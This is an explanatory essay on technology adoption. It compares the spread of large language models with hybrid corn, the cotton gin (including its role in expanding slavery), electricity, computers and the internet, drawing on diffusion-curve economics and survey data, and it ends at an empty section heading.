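# How the Adoption of Large Language Models Compares with the Cotton Gin, Electricity, the Computer and the Internet

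## What counts as adopting a technology?

A large language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text that can write, answer questions and carry out tasks given in ordinary language. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next fragment more likely. Further training steers it towards replies that people find useful. Most people use such a model through a chat window like ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. They type a question or paste in a document and get a reply within seconds. Others use one without opening a chat, because companies have built language models into search engines, word processors and programming tools. Programmers also hand over whole jobs, such as finding and fixing a bug, and come back later for the result. Surveys usually ask about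 generative AI, a wider category that includes systems producing images and sound, but language models are the main part of it.

ChatGPT and its rivals reached hundreds of millions of users within a few years, and people often say that no earlier technology spread so fast. The usual comparisons are electricity, the personal computer and the internet. The cotton gin, a machine from the 1790s that separates cotton fibre from its seeds, is a less obvious comparison but in some ways a more instructive one. Whether large language models did spread faster depends a good deal on what "adopting" means. Someone who asks a chatbot one question a month, or a household in 1910 with a single electric bulb, counts as an adopter in some statistics and barely registers in others. Economists developed most of the concepts needed to define and measure adoption by studying the spread of hybrid corn.

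### The diffusion curve

Hybrid corn is grown from seed that breeders produce by crossing inbred lines. It yields roughly 15 to 20% more than the older open-pollinated varieties, and American farmers switched to it from the 1930s onwards. Sutch, in *Adoption of Hybrid Corn*, calls this a story that every economist knows. They know it because of Zvi Griliches's *Hybrid Corn* (1957), which used the percentage of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed each year, in 31 states and 132 smaller districts, to study why the switch came so much earlier and faster in some places than in others. In Iowa the share rose from 6% in 1935 to 90% in 1940, by which time farmers in Alabama had hardly started to switch.

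A graph of this kind, with the share of possible users (or here, of possible acres) plotted over time, is a diffusion curve. Nearly all of Griliches's curves had the shape of a stretched S: a slow start, a steep middle and a slow finish. The logistic formula describes that shape:

share(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

K is the share at which the curve levels off, which was 100% in Iowa, 80% in Alabama and only 53% in Louisiana. b sets the speed of adoption, and a shifts the whole curve earlier or later without changing its shape. At any moment the share grows at a rate of b × share × (K − share) / K. Growth is therefore slow when few farmers have the seed or when the share is close to K, and fastest when the share is half of K.

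The formula can also be used to convert b into years. Rearranged, it becomes ln(share / (K − share)) = a + bt, a straight line that rises by b every year. The left-hand side is ln(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2, when the share is 10% of the ceiling, and ln(0.9/0.1), or about +2.2, when it is 90%. The line therefore takes 4.4/b years to rise the 4.4 between those points. Griliches estimated b at 1.02 for Iowa and 0.51 for Alabama, so going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling took about 4.3 years in Iowa and 8.6 in Alabama. The formula fits the recorded shares closely. With time counted from 1940, Iowa's a is about 2.2, and the formula gives 5% for 1935 and 90% for 1940, compared with recorded shares of 6% and 90%.

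The curves differed mostly because expected profits differed. Griliches attributed the date when the switch began in an area to the profits seed companies could expect there, and the speed and ceiling of adoption, at least in part, to the profits farmers could expect. A 15 to 20% gain in yield adds more bushels on good land than on poor land, so farmers on good land switched faster.

Slow spread can reflect slow supply as easily as slow acceptance. Breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each region, and the South had no satisfactory ones before the middle of the 1940s, so a southern farmer who planted the old seed in 1940 was still waiting for a suitable product. Supply is much less of a problem for a service that anyone with an internet connection can open than for a seed or a power line. The measured speed of adoption also depends on the start date, and there is no natural one because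 a logistic curve never quite touches zero. Griliches counted from the year in which an area passed 10% of its ceiling, but counting from the breeding breakthrough of 1918 would have made Iowa's four-year switch a 22-year one. The choice of start date matters just as much for electricity or AI.

In the thesis, Griliches called the choice of curve somewhat arbitrary and treated the logistic as a summary device, a slightly fancier average. Much later, Griliches was "not entirely happy" with a curve in which adoption depends only on time, and recalled an alternative in which better seed and falling prices drove adoption directly. Trajtenberg argued in *The Diffusion of Innovations* that relying on the logistic can seriously bias comparisons of diffusion speed. Trajtenberg proposed using Gini's expected mean difference instead, which is in effect the average gap between the adoption dates of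 two randomly chosen adopters.

In practice, the ceiling K is also hard to estimate early in a technology's spread. Griliches tried values of K until the transformed data fell on a straight line, which works only once the curve has begun to flatten. While the share is far below the ceiling, the formula is nearly the same as K × e^(a + bt), which is exponential growth, so a high ceiling with a late start fits the data as well as a low ceiling with an early start. Data from the first few years of language-model use therefore cannot establish its final level.

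### Adoption rate and intensity of use

Individual farmers in Iowa switched to hybrid corn gradually. Griliches (1960) pointed out in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* that almost none of them planted their whole corn acreage with hybrid seed the first time they tried it. Most planted it on a small part of their land and waited to see how it did. The share of farmers who had tried hybrid seed was therefore much higher than the share of land planted with it, so counting farmers would have made the seed look more popular in 1937 than counting acres.

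An adoption rate is the proportion of a stated group, such as adults, farmers, workers, households or firms, that uses a technology at a given date. Intensity of use is how much the adopters use it, measured in hours a week or in the share of tasks they do with it. A group with a much lower adoption rate can still use a technology more in total. Suppose that in an office of 100 people, fifty spend ten minutes a week with a chatbot. The adoption rate is 50%, and total use is a little over eight hours a week. In another office of 100, only five people use one, all of them programmers, for two hours every working day. The adoption rate is 5%, and total use is fifty hours a week.

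Measuring how much a technology is used, rather than how many people have it, also changes the shape of the adoption curve. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006) compiled data on about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries over 200 years, measuring the amount of use where they could. For payment cards, they used the number of transactions per person, where an older study would have used the share of people who own a card. When they tried to fit a logistic curve to each of 5,700 technology-country pairs, it fit poorly for 3,507 of them, about six in ten.

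For 23% of the pairs, the fitting procedure failed to settle on an answer because the data had too little curvature. In 210 cases the fitted curve placed the start of adoption before the technology's invention. In others, use fell relative to population although no better technology had appeared, as happened with cars in Tanzania. The largest group after the pairs with no fit, 1,171 pairs, failed because their measure of use has no fixed ceiling. Distance flown per person, for example, can keep rising as long as incomes do, whereas the share of people who fly cannot pass 100%.

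There is some reason to doubt the results for the last group, because Comin and colleagues decided in advance which technologies had a moving ceiling. A quantity per person, unlike a percentage, need not level off at any particular point, so the S-curve disappears partly because of what they chose to measure. Still, without those 1,171 pairs, the logistic fails in about 41% of cases. Either way, we can infer little about the amount of use from an S-curve in the number of users, since use may still be rising steeply after nearly everyone has adopted the technology.

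A country can also get a technology soon after its invention and still use it less than other countries do. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo studied 31 technologies in 139 countries. They found that adoption lags, the years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, have become much shorter, but that developing economies use the technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones.

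### General-purpose technologies

Some technologies matter to a single trade and others to nearly all of them. Economists call the second kind general-purpose technologies, a term that Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg popularized in a 1995 paper that called them possible "engines of growth". (The abbreviation, GPT, is unrelated to the one in ChatGPT, which stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", a type of language model.) In their account, a general-purpose technology spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the fields that use it.

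A general purpose technology differs from a merely popular product because it leads to further inventions. Steam-powered factories drove their machines from one central shaft, and the machines that needed the most power had to stand near it. Once each machine had its own electric motor, owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work, which helped make the assembly line possible. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey give this as one example of what electricity enabled in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*. They also require that nothing else could easily replace the technology. This excludes the felt-tipped pen, which people use everywhere but could easily replace with a pencil.

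In their 2005 book *Economic Transformations*, the same three economists listed 24 general-purpose technologies, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. The list includes electricity, the computer and the internet, but not the cotton gin. Joel Mokyr (2006), reviewing the book, observed that the list's boundaries are debatable, since it includes ships but omits the screw, which is used in almost every mechanical device. But no reasonable revision would add the gin. Even the loose definition offered by Bekar and colleagues, which admits single-use technologies such as the railway, requires that most of the economy use them. The gin did one job for one crop and was used close to the cotton fields, although the cotton itself travelled widely.

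The cotton gin is still worth including in the comparison, because how widely a technology is used does not determine how much it changes. The economic historian Alexander Field chose the gin as his example of a single-purpose invention with arguably large effects on productivity and much else, and Bekar and colleagues accept that such inventions exist. The gin's success helped to extend plantation slavery across the American South, which shows that a machine with one purpose can reorganise a society for the worse. Bekar and colleagues also note that lasers meet all their criteria for a general-purpose technology, with uses from astronomy to shop checkouts, but entered the existing economy without much disruption.

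Large language models did not exist in 2005, so judging whether they are a general-purpose technology requires newer evidence. *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock, is the best-known evidence on how widely they could be used. It examines the tasks that make up American occupations and counts a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes with no loss of quality. About 80% of workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% had at least half. Roughly 15% of all tasks were exposed with a language model alone, and between 47 and 56% with additional software built around the model. Most of the potential therefore depended on software that other people would have to invent and build, as is expected of a general-purpose technology.

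These are estimates of what could happen. The people and the AI model that rated the tasks judged job descriptions and didn't observe anyone at work, so exposure should never be treated as adoption. Improvement is easier to establish, since language models have gone from answering questions to carrying out long programming jobs. It is doubtful that they meet the requirement of having no substitute. A search engine or a colleague could still do much of what people ask of a chatbot, only more slowly, whereas almost nothing in a modern office would work without electricity.

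In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) already treat AI as a general-purpose technology, alongside electricity and computing. That view seems more likely to be right, though it may be too early for a firm verdict. Bekar and colleagues judge that the electronic computer clearly was not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990, with no identifiable year in which it became one.

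### Two meanings of probability

Measuring adoption is mostly a matter of counting, but forecasts of where AI will lead often come as probabilities, and "probability" has two meanings. One is long-run frequency. A fair die shows a six in about a sixth of many throws, and an insurer who puts the yearly chance of a house fire at 1 in 300 can check the figure against thousands of houses. The other is degree of belief, or subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 that states how strongly a person expects an event, including one that has never happened before. Someone whose probability for an event is 0.1 should think $10 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the event occurs. Degrees of belief have to obey the same arithmetic as frequencies, so a person who gives 0.1 to an event must give 0.9 to its not happening, but two people can both obey the arithmetic and still give the same event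 probabilities of 0.01 and 0.5. A forecaster's record can be checked over many forecasts, since about one in ten of the events to which a good forecaster gives 10% should come true. A single forecast can't be checked this way, so a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction can only be a degree of belief.

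## How fast did the cotton gin spread, and with what consequences?

The cotton gin spread quickly for a farm machine of the 1790s, largely because planters copied it without paying for it. Its speed is hard to measure because nobody counted gins the way Griliches could count acres of hybrid corn. The answer also depends on which gin one means, since people had cleaned cotton with machines for more than a thousand years before Eli Whitney built a new kind on a Georgia plantation in 1793. Some of the older kinds stayed in use for seventy years afterwards.

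### From rollers to teeth

"Gin" is short for "engine", and the name covers all machines, old and new, that separate cotton fibre, or lint, from the seeds. The oldest was a thin roller that the ginner pushed over the cotton on a flat stone, like a rolling pin, to pinch out the seeds. The churka, which people in India and China used for centuries, had two rollers that turned in opposite directions and drew the lint through a gap too narrow for the seeds. *Development of the Cotton Gin* (Hughs, Holt and colleagues, 2020) puts the churka's output at about 5 pounds of lint a day, five times that of the single roller.

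American planters were using roller gins by 1750 and had improved them considerably by the time Whitney arrived. The ginner turned the rollers of a foot gin with a treadle and flywheel, which left both hands free to feed in the cotton. The work was heavy, skilled and sometimes dangerous. A barrel gin ran several sets of rollers from one water wheel or team of animals, but each set still needed a person to feed it, so output per worker hardly rose. In 1788 Joseph Eve designed a roller gin that fed itself and worked, but it was expensive and temperamental, and most planters stayed with the foot gin.

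Planters grew two sorts of cotton. Long-staple cotton has long fibres and a smooth seed that comes away easily, but in the United States it grew only along a strip of the southern coast. Short-staple or upland cotton grows across much of the South, but its fuzzy seed clings to the lint. The historian Ariel Ron rejects the usual story that only Whitney's machine could clean short-staple cotton. Some farmers used Eve's gin on it, Ron notes in *How Eli Whitney Single-handedly Started the Civil War*, a 2025 article in the magazine Commonplace. Hughs and colleagues write that until about 1786, Americans used their roller gins only on short-staple cotton.

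Whitney's gin pulled the fibres off the seeds with wire teeth instead of pinching them. The teeth, set in rows on a wooden cylinder, drew the fibres through slots in a metal plate that were too narrow for the seeds, and a rotating brush swept the lint off the teeth. In the machine he patented on 14 March 1794, the teeth tended to fall out, and the ginner had to stop after every batch to dig out the cleaned seeds. Hodgen Holmes, a mechanic from Augusta, Georgia, patented a gin in 1796 that dealt with both problems. He replaced the teeth with circular saws, which were much more durable, and opened the bottom of the box so that the seeds fell out while the machine kept running. Nearly all later gins for upland cotton follow his design.

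Holmes may also have been first. *Hidden Histories of the Cotton Gin* (Reid, 2021) reports that President Washington signed a caveat, a temporary protection for an invention, for Holmes on 24 March 1789. That date must be wrong, because Washington became president on 30 April.

The new gin's advantage in speed depends on which older method it is compared with. Whitney told Thomas Jefferson in 1793 that one man turning the machine was required to clean 50 pounds of lint a day, that he usually finished by one in the afternoon, and that on some days he cleaned 60 to 80 pounds. A worker picking out seeds by hand cleaned about a pound a day, hence the popular claim of a fiftyfold gain. The gain over the churka was at least tenfold. But Whitney also put the average for a foot gin at 25 pounds a day, which would make the new machine only two or three times as fast.

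### Copies and lawsuits

Whitney and Phineas Miller, the plantation's manager, formed a partnership to exploit the invention. They planned to clean the planters' cotton themselves for a share of it, as millers did with grain, rather than sell gins. The usual figure for that share is two-fifths, though Invention & Technology's *The Man Who Made Cotton King* gives one-third.

From the start, demand for the gin exceeded what Whitney and Miller could supply. According to the Eli Whitney Museum's *The Inventor*, planters who saw the first demonstration had whole fields sown with short-staple cotton because of it, and somebody broke into the workshop to examine the machine. Days after the partnership began, Miller wrote to Whitney, urging him to have a large number of gins ready and reporting that two more people claimed the invention. History Weblog's *Struggle to Patent the Cotton Gin* (2020)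 reprints the letter from an early memoir.

The partners could not keep up with demand, and planters resented the fee. Anyone with some tools and basic carpentry skills could build a working copy. The planter Daniel Clark designed Mississippi's first copy in the summer of 1795 from a traveller's drawings of a gin in Georgia. By 1797 Whitney had built 28 machines, none of them in use. The partners filed 60 lawsuits in Georgia alone and lost them before juries full of the planters' friends. When they offered licences instead, Georgia's governor complained in 1800 that they wanted $200 for "the mere liberty of using a ginning machine" and called monopolies odious. The courts eventually upheld the patent, and several southern states paid Whitney about $90,000 in all, but most of it went to debts and legal costs.

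The failure of the patent probably made the gin spread faster. Profit and supply determined how fast hybrid corn spread, and copying made the gin more profitable to use and easier to get. According to Invention & Technology, an acre of upland cotton brought in $40, compared with $8 or less for planters' earlier crops. A fee of two-fifths would have taken $16 of the $40. With copied gins, planters avoided the fee and didn't have to wait for a single workshop in Connecticut to supply the whole South.

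### Nearly everywhere in five years, and not everywhere in seventy

Two statements about the gin's spread seem to contradict each other. John Hebron Moore wrote in a history of Mississippi agriculture that almost every plantation had one of the new gins by 1800, five years after Clark built the first. Angela Lakwete found in *Inventing the Cotton Gin* (2003), the standard history of the machine, that the foot gin stayed in use until the mid-1860s. AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney’s cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* quotes both and treats Moore's remark as though it covered plantations in general.

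If Mississippi was typical, the gin took about as long to spread as hybrid corn did in Iowa. This comparison is very uncertain because Mississippi was a thinly settled frontier, and "almost every plantation" is a historian's summary rather than a count, and it leaves out small farms. No data series exists from which to draw a diffusion curve for the whole South.

Both statements can be true, because a planter who owned a new saw gin was an adopter even if he also used a foot gin. Growers of long-staple cotton had a good reason to keep their roller gins, since buyers paid them for long fibres, which the saw gin's teeth tore. As late as 1840, each of their double-roller gins produced only about 25 pounds a day. Long-staple cotton was a small part of the American crop by then, so roller gins could stay in use for decades while nearly all the cotton went through saw gins. Ron adds that gin makers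 kept producing and improving roller gins, and that planters used them widely into the 1820s and later.

AI Impacts, a research project on how AI might develop, studied the cotton gin while searching for past technologies that jumped far ahead of the previous trend. It collected claims about how many pounds of cotton a person could clean in a day with each kind of gin, sorted them by credibility, and kept those that set a new record. It then assumed that the record had been growing exponentially and calculated how many years of growth at the old rate would have produced each jump.

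An improved 1795 version of Whitney's gin was 23 years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts had no believable figure for the original machine, but reasoned that it was worth at most 25 years of progress, and 13 if it accounted for half the progress since Eve's gin. It therefore published an estimate of 10 to 25 years. Progress before Whitney was about 4% a year in this dataset, and 23 years at that rate multiplies output by about two and a half, which is a large improvement but far less than fiftyfold.

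The data are weak. They are mostly second- or third-hand remarks about unnamed gins, dated to when the remark was made rather than when the machine was built. By the same method, the foot gin and Eve's gin each represent more than a thousand years of progress, which AI Impacts thinks may simply reflect missing records. Whitney's highest estimate, 1,250 pounds per person per day, is so far above later figures that AI Impacts rejected it as an exaggeration. Pounds per person per day also leaves out the price of the machine, the animals that drove it and the quality of the lint. Planters presumably cared about the cost of producing a dollar's worth of clean cotton, and AI Impacts doubts that this measure improved in a large jump, partly because the foot gin stayed in use for so long.

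### Did the gin cause the cotton boom?

American cotton output grew enormously after 1793, and many textbooks credit the gin. The figures below come from the official series in the Census Bureau's *Hay, Cotton, Cottonseed, Shorn Wool, and Tobacco*, except for the 1790 figure. That one comes from Lewis Cecil Gray's history of southern agriculture, as cited in Macmillan's *Growth of Cotton Production in the United States, 1790–1830*.

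| Year | 1790 | 1791 | 1792 | 1793 | 1794 | 1796 | 1798 | 1800 | 1810 | 1859 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, thousands of 500-pound bales | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 17 | 21 | 31 | 73 | 178 | 4,508 |

Cotton output was clearly growing before the gin. The safest year at which to divide the figures is 1792, because some planters may have sown more in the spring of 1793 after seeing Whitney's model. Output nearly doubled between 1790 and 1792, growing just under 40% a year. It then grew about twelvefold between 1792 and 1800, or roughly 37% a year, so growth did not speed up after the gin. AI Impacts came to much the same conclusion, and found that exports from before 1790 also fit the trend.

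The early figures are rough, however. The U.S. Department of Agriculture's *Cotton Crop of the United States, 1790-1911* (1912) took its output totals up to 1834 from a report by Treasury Secretary Levi Woodbury, who wrote about forty years after Whitney's invention. Gray's bale counts are surely estimates, because at about 478 pounds of lint to a bale they convert to the round totals of 1.5 million pounds in 1790, 8 million in 1795 and 35 million in 1800.

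Steady growth in total output may also hide a shift from long-staple to short-staple cotton. According to Bay Path University's *Cotton Is King*, the South grew about 5 million pounds in 1793, almost all of it long-staple from the Sea Islands of South Carolina, and the state sent only 6.5 million pounds of long-staple to market in 1800. If so, most of the other 28 million pounds grown in 1800 must have been short-staple, which the South had barely grown seven years earlier. Roller gins already worked well on long-staple cotton, so the new gin was most useful for short-staple, the kind whose output grew fastest after 1793. It is also easier to double a tiny crop in two years than to keep up that pace for ten. The unbroken trend is therefore good evidence that the gin did not start the boom, but weak evidence that the boom would have continued without it.

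British demand started the cotton boom. Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning frame of 1769 and the machines that followed had left British mills short of raw cotton. Ron considers this demand far more important than any method of ginning, and notes that the United States was already Britain's largest supplier by 1802, before Whitney's gin could have had much effect. The date is less convincing than Ron suggests, given Moore's evidence that copies of the gin were all over Mississippi by 1800. But Ron persuasively traces the popular story of the gin's importance to the patent suits. Miller, who wanted to be paid for the gin, argued there that cotton could never have succeeded in much of the South without Whitney, and the judge repeated the argument in the decision.

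### From less work in cleaning to more slavery

The number of enslaved people in the United States grew from 697,624 in the 1790 census to nearly four million in the 1860 census. Prologue Magazine's *Eli Whitney's Patent for the Cotton Gin* (2004) presents this increase as a consequence of the gin, but the country's whole population grew eightfold over the same period, so the increase alone is weak evidence of the gin's effect. Where enslaved people lived and what they did is better evidence. According to the Eli Whitney Museum's *The Cotton Gin and Its Legacies*, cotton grew from a minor crop in 1790 to the main plantation crop by 1860, when about 2.5 million enslaved people lived in the cotton-growing regions.

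The cotton gin reduced the labour needed to clean cotton but raised the demand for labour overall. Cheaper cleaning made each acre more profitable, so planters sowed more acres and needed more people to work them. Workers still had to plant the crop, weed it and pick it by hand, and American farmers did not take up mechanical pickers until after the Second World War.

Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that 100 pounds of lint take 20 days of field work and, at a pound a day by hand, another 100 days to clean. A gin that cleans 50 pounds a day cuts the cleaning to 2 days and the total from 120 days to 22. If planters had kept growing the same amount, they would have needed less than a fifth of the labour. But output grew about twelvefold between 1792 and 1800, which raises the total to 264 days (12 × 22), more than twice the original, and field work alone from 20 days to 240. Where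 planters already had foot gins, cleaning had taken only about 4 days, so the new gin saved much less labour.

Planters could keep expanding only because demand grew with supply, which kept the price from collapsing. Mechanised mills turned cheap cotton into cheap cloth, which far more people could afford. New varieties of the plant and steamboats to carry the bales also helped production grow. By the middle of the nineteenth century, the United States was growing three-quarters of the world's cotton, according to the National Archives' *Patent for Cotton Gin (1794)*.

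The extra workers were enslaved because Southern planters could buy people, and cotton profits gave them the means. In a free labour market, they would have had to offer better wages to attract more workers. *The Disaster of Innovation*, an essay on a site for history teachers, adds that cotton suited slavery because a single overseer could watch, and punish, dozens of people working in a gang. The essay says that the gin may have spared a few individuals the painful work of picking out seeds, but that its introduction was a disaster for enslaved people as a whole.

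Cotton also needed land. In the 1830s the federal government expelled the Cherokee, Chickasaw, Choctaw, Creek and Seminole from the Southeast, and white owners planted cotton on much of the land taken from them. The Eli Whitney Museum estimates that at least 60,000 people were forced west and that more than 8,000 of them died on the way.

Much of this would probably have happened without Whitney. British mills wanted the cotton, slavery was already legal across the South, and inventors were improving roller gins both before and after 1793. Lakwete stresses this continuity. The gin is best seen as having made the expansion cheaper and faster, particularly inland, and perhaps larger.

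### What people made of it at the time

Planters were delighted with the machine but angry at its owners. Someone offered Whitney a hundred guineas, about twice the yearly salary of the teaching job that had brought him south, for all rights to the first small model. Jefferson, who oversaw patents as Secretary of State, asked detailed questions and considered ordering one for family use. William Johnson, the judge who finally ruled for Whitney, said that people "depressed with poverty and sunk in idleness" had suddenly become rich and respectable.

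The recorded doubts were commercial. In 1796, when the crop was ten million pounds, planters began to worry about a glut. History Weblog's *Eli Whitney Patents Cotton Gin* (2020) includes an anecdote about a planter who looked over a new harvest and swore off cotton, saying that the gin house held enough "to make stockings for all the people in America". By 1800, output had more than tripled again.

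Textile makers had a more serious complaint, that the gin's teeth tore the fibres and left them shorter and harder to spin into yarn. Whitney's *Cotton gin petition* of June 1793 had promised lint with fewer broken seeds and "said to be more valuable" than the ordinary kind, but merchants and spinners found the opposite. Lakwete writes that the machine produced large quantities of fibre but destroyed the qualities that textile makers had valued. The mills nevertheless learned to work with the poorer lint because there was so much of it.

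### Did Whitney hope to end slavery?

In a popular version of the story, Whitney wanted to reduce slavery but ended up entrenching it. Prologue Magazine writes that Whitney had thought less manual work in processing cotton "might spell an end for slavery", but cites no document. The American Battlefield Trust's *Eli Whitney* attributes a similar hope to him.

Whitney's own account from the time, a letter to his father dated 11 September 1793 and printed in the *Correspondence of Eli Whitney*, never mentions slavery. Whitney writes that some gentlemen at the plantation had said a machine for cleaning cotton would be a great thing for the country and for its inventor, and that Miller had offered to cover the costs and split the profits. He also writes that the gin saves labour "without throwing any class of People out of business", which someone hoping to make slavery redundant would be unlikely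 to say. The business plan is also hard to reconcile with such a hope, since a share of every planter's cotton is worth more when planters grow more. Ron, who debunks the Whitney legend point by point, does not mention an antislavery motive. A private hope can't be ruled out, but there is little reason to believe in one without a document from Whitney.

The story of the failed good intention has also been used in arguments about AI. In a post on an online forum about AI risk, one writer asks readers to imagine that they live in the South in 1793, believe that the treatment of the people who process cotton is the great moral question of the day, and succeed in building a machine to do the work instead. The writer argues that such a machine could make life worse, and that people who look forward to AI doing many human jobs rarely allow for this possibility. On this view, AI could do harm without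 escaping human control or concentrating power in a few hands, because people and prices adjust to it in ways that nobody intended. The writer expects AI to be especially unpredictable because so much of what it produces acts directly on people's minds.

The post repeats the doubtful claim about Whitney's motive, but its argument doesn't depend on it. Whatever Whitney wanted, a machine that reduced one kind of drudgery helped to expand a much worse system of forced labour. Another weakness of the comparison is that the gin raised the demand for field workers because it mechanised one step and left the others to be done by hand. An AI system that took over one part of a job could also raise the demand for people to do the rest, but one that took over the whole job would not. And the harm in the South came from laws that let planters buy the workers they wanted. Whitney did write in the letter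 home that "something which cannot be foreseen" might upset the plan, but was worried about losing the profits.

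## How long did electricity, the computer and the internet take to spread?

Nobody counted cotton gins as they spread, but American statisticians counted the homes with electric service and, later, the workers with computers. Electricity took about seventy years to get from the first commercial power station to nearly every farm. The computer took 24 years to get from the first mass-market models to more than half of all workers, and the internet took six years to get from its commercial opening to two in five workers. These times don't establish that adoption steadily accelerated, because the first is for farms and the others are for workers, and each ends at a different level of adoption. The broader claim that technologies have spread faster and faster for two centuries depends mostly on economists' estimates for many countries, which are much less certain than the counts.

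### Electricity in homes and on farms

Before a household could use an electric lamp or iron, a company had to run a line down the street and an electrician had to wire the house. Thomas Edison opened the first commercial power station, on Pearl Street in New York, in 1882, but it supplied only a small district. Few people knew how to do the wiring. According to the Census Bureau's *History and the Census*, the country had 50,717 electricians in 1900, the first year the census listed them separately, and 212,964 in 1920.

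In 1920, 35% of American homes had electricity, and by 1929 68% did. These figures come from a study guide, Shmoop's *The 1920s Statistics*, but they fit the official historical series that Esposito and Zhang use, in which about two-fifths of homes had electric service around 1922. Electricity therefore took 38 years, from 1882 to 1920, to reach the first third of homes and only nine more to reach the second third.

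Electricity reached farms much later. Only 2% of them had it in 1920 and 9% in 1929. Farms were about a fifth of American homes at the time, so more than 80% of the other homes must already have had it. Utilities seldom built lines more than a mile or two beyond a town, and they first estimated the profit from each farm along the way, much as seed companies took hybrid corn to the best land first. Most of the farmers without electricity in 1930 lacked it because no company had offered it to them. In 1935 President Roosevelt set up the Rural Electrification Administration, which lent money to cooperatives that farmers formed to build their own lines. The share of farms with electricity rose from about 11% in 1932 to 25% in 1940 and, according to Transanchor's timeline *Farm electrification nearly universal*, to nearly all by the early 1950s.

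### Computers and the internet

Figures for computers and the internet come from the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of American households to which the government sometimes adds questions. From 1984 these covered whether employed adults used a computer at work, and later whether they used the internet there. Esposito and Zhang collect most of the results for workers. The 2001 figure for computers comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Internet Use at Work in 2001* (2002). The household figures come from Day, Janus and Davis's Census Bureau report, *Computer and Internet Use in the United States*.

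| | 1984 | 1989 | 1993 | 1997 | 2000 | 2001 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers using a computer at work | 25% | 37% | 46% | – | – | 54% | 56% |
| Workers using the internet at work | – | – | – | 16% | 26% | 42% | 42% |
| Households with a computer | 8% | – | – | – | – | – | 62% |
| Households with internet access | – | – | – | 18% | – | 50% | 55% |

Employers usually decided whether computers were used at work. A firm had to buy the machines and software and train people to use them, and an employee could then become a computer user without choosing to. The question allowed only yes or no, so the answers show what share of people used a computer but not how much they used it.

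Personal computers must have spread more slowly than the 25% figure for 1984 suggests. The first mass-market models, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977, seven years earlier. But the survey asked about computers in general, so the 25% includes some people who used a terminal connected to their company's mainframe, a large central computer of a kind that businesses had used since the 1950s.

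Growth was also slow afterwards. The share of workers using a computer rose by 21 percentage points in the nine years from 1984 to 1993, and then by only about one point a year. The share of homes with electricity had risen by 33 points in the nine years from 1920. A logistic curve that levels off at 60% passes close to the computer figures for 1984, 1989, 1993 and 2003. It takes about 28 years to go from a tenth to nine-tenths of that ceiling, compared with about four for hybrid corn in Iowa. The ceiling is a guess that happens to fit, but it is plausible for 2003, when cooks and cleaners had little use for a computer at work.

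Internet use at work rose by ten percentage points in the three years to 2000, then by sixteen in about a year, and then stopped rising. Part of the sixteen-point jump may come from a change of definition, if the earlier surveys did not count people who only sent e-mail. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Internet Use at Work in 2003* (2005) describes its figure of about two in five as the share who "connected to the Internet or used e-mail while on the job", and the 2001 release uses nearly the same words. Some of the increase was certainly real, since home use also rose quickly, from 18% in 1997 to 50% in 2001.

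A household that wanted the internet needed a computer, a telephone line, a modem to connect them and a subscription. The computer was the expensive part, and many families still did not have one. In 2003, Day and colleagues found that 35% of households headed by someone aged 65 or over had a computer, as did 28% of those whose head had not finished high school.

### Working out when a technology arrived

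Most countries have no surveys like these, especially for the nineteenth century. But in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated adoption lags (the years from invention to arrival) for 15 technologies in 166 countries, and found an average of 45 years (47 in their 2008 draft). They inferred when each technology arrived from later records of how much of it a country used, such as the tonnage of its steamships or the kilowatt-hours it generated, rather than from records of first use. The usage records come from a collection that ends in 2003, which Comin and Hobijn describe in *The CHAT Dataset* (2009). Comin, Hobijn and Rovito used the same collection to test the logistic curve.

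The method depends on the shape of the usage curve. In the model, a technology reaches a country as a stream of successive versions, such as better and better tractors, and each addition to the range makes the technology more productive. Going from one version to two makes a large difference, and going from 100 to 101 makes hardly any. Use therefore grows very fast just after the technology arrives and then more and more slowly. Apart from some terms that adjust for the country's income, the equation is:

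ln(use) = A + B × t + C × ln(t − T)

Here t is the year, and T, the unknown, is the year the technology arrived. A sets the height of the curve in each country, B is a steady trend, and C determines how strongly the curve bends. For any one technology, B and C are the same in every country.

The last term adds C / (t − T) to the yearly growth rate, which is large when t is close to T and shrinks as the years pass. If C is 1 and use in 1950 is growing 10 percentage points a year faster than the trend, then t − T is 10, and the technology arrived in 1940. If use is growing only 2 points faster, t − T is 50, and the technology arrived in 1900. A country that uses twice as much throughout has a higher A but the same T, so low use alone does not make a country look like a late adopter.

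Comin and Hobijn estimated B and C from American data, which they trusted most, and then looked for the A and T that best fitted each other country. In their example, merchant shipping, they date steam and motor ships from the first American steamboat patent, in 1788. The American curve is already rather flat when the records begin, which suggests that the ships arrived in 1813, a lag of 25 years. The curves for Argentina, Japan and Nigeria are steeper and suggest arrivals in 1868, 1901 and 1959. The Nigerian date is for the country's own merchant fleet, since foreign steamships had called at its ports long before. The equation fits the Japanese data badly because the Second World War destroyed nearly all of Japan's merchant ships, which the model doesn't account for.

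The usage lag, which Comin and Hobijn also describe, is a simpler measure that doesn't need the model. It is the number of years since the United States last used as much of a technology as another country uses now. Fink and colleagues give the example of Vietnam, where the use of personal computers in 1994 reached the American level of 1980, a usage lag of 14 years. But a country can have a long usage lag either because it adopted the technology late or because it has used little of it since, and the measure doesn't separate the two.

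### Two centuries of shorter lags

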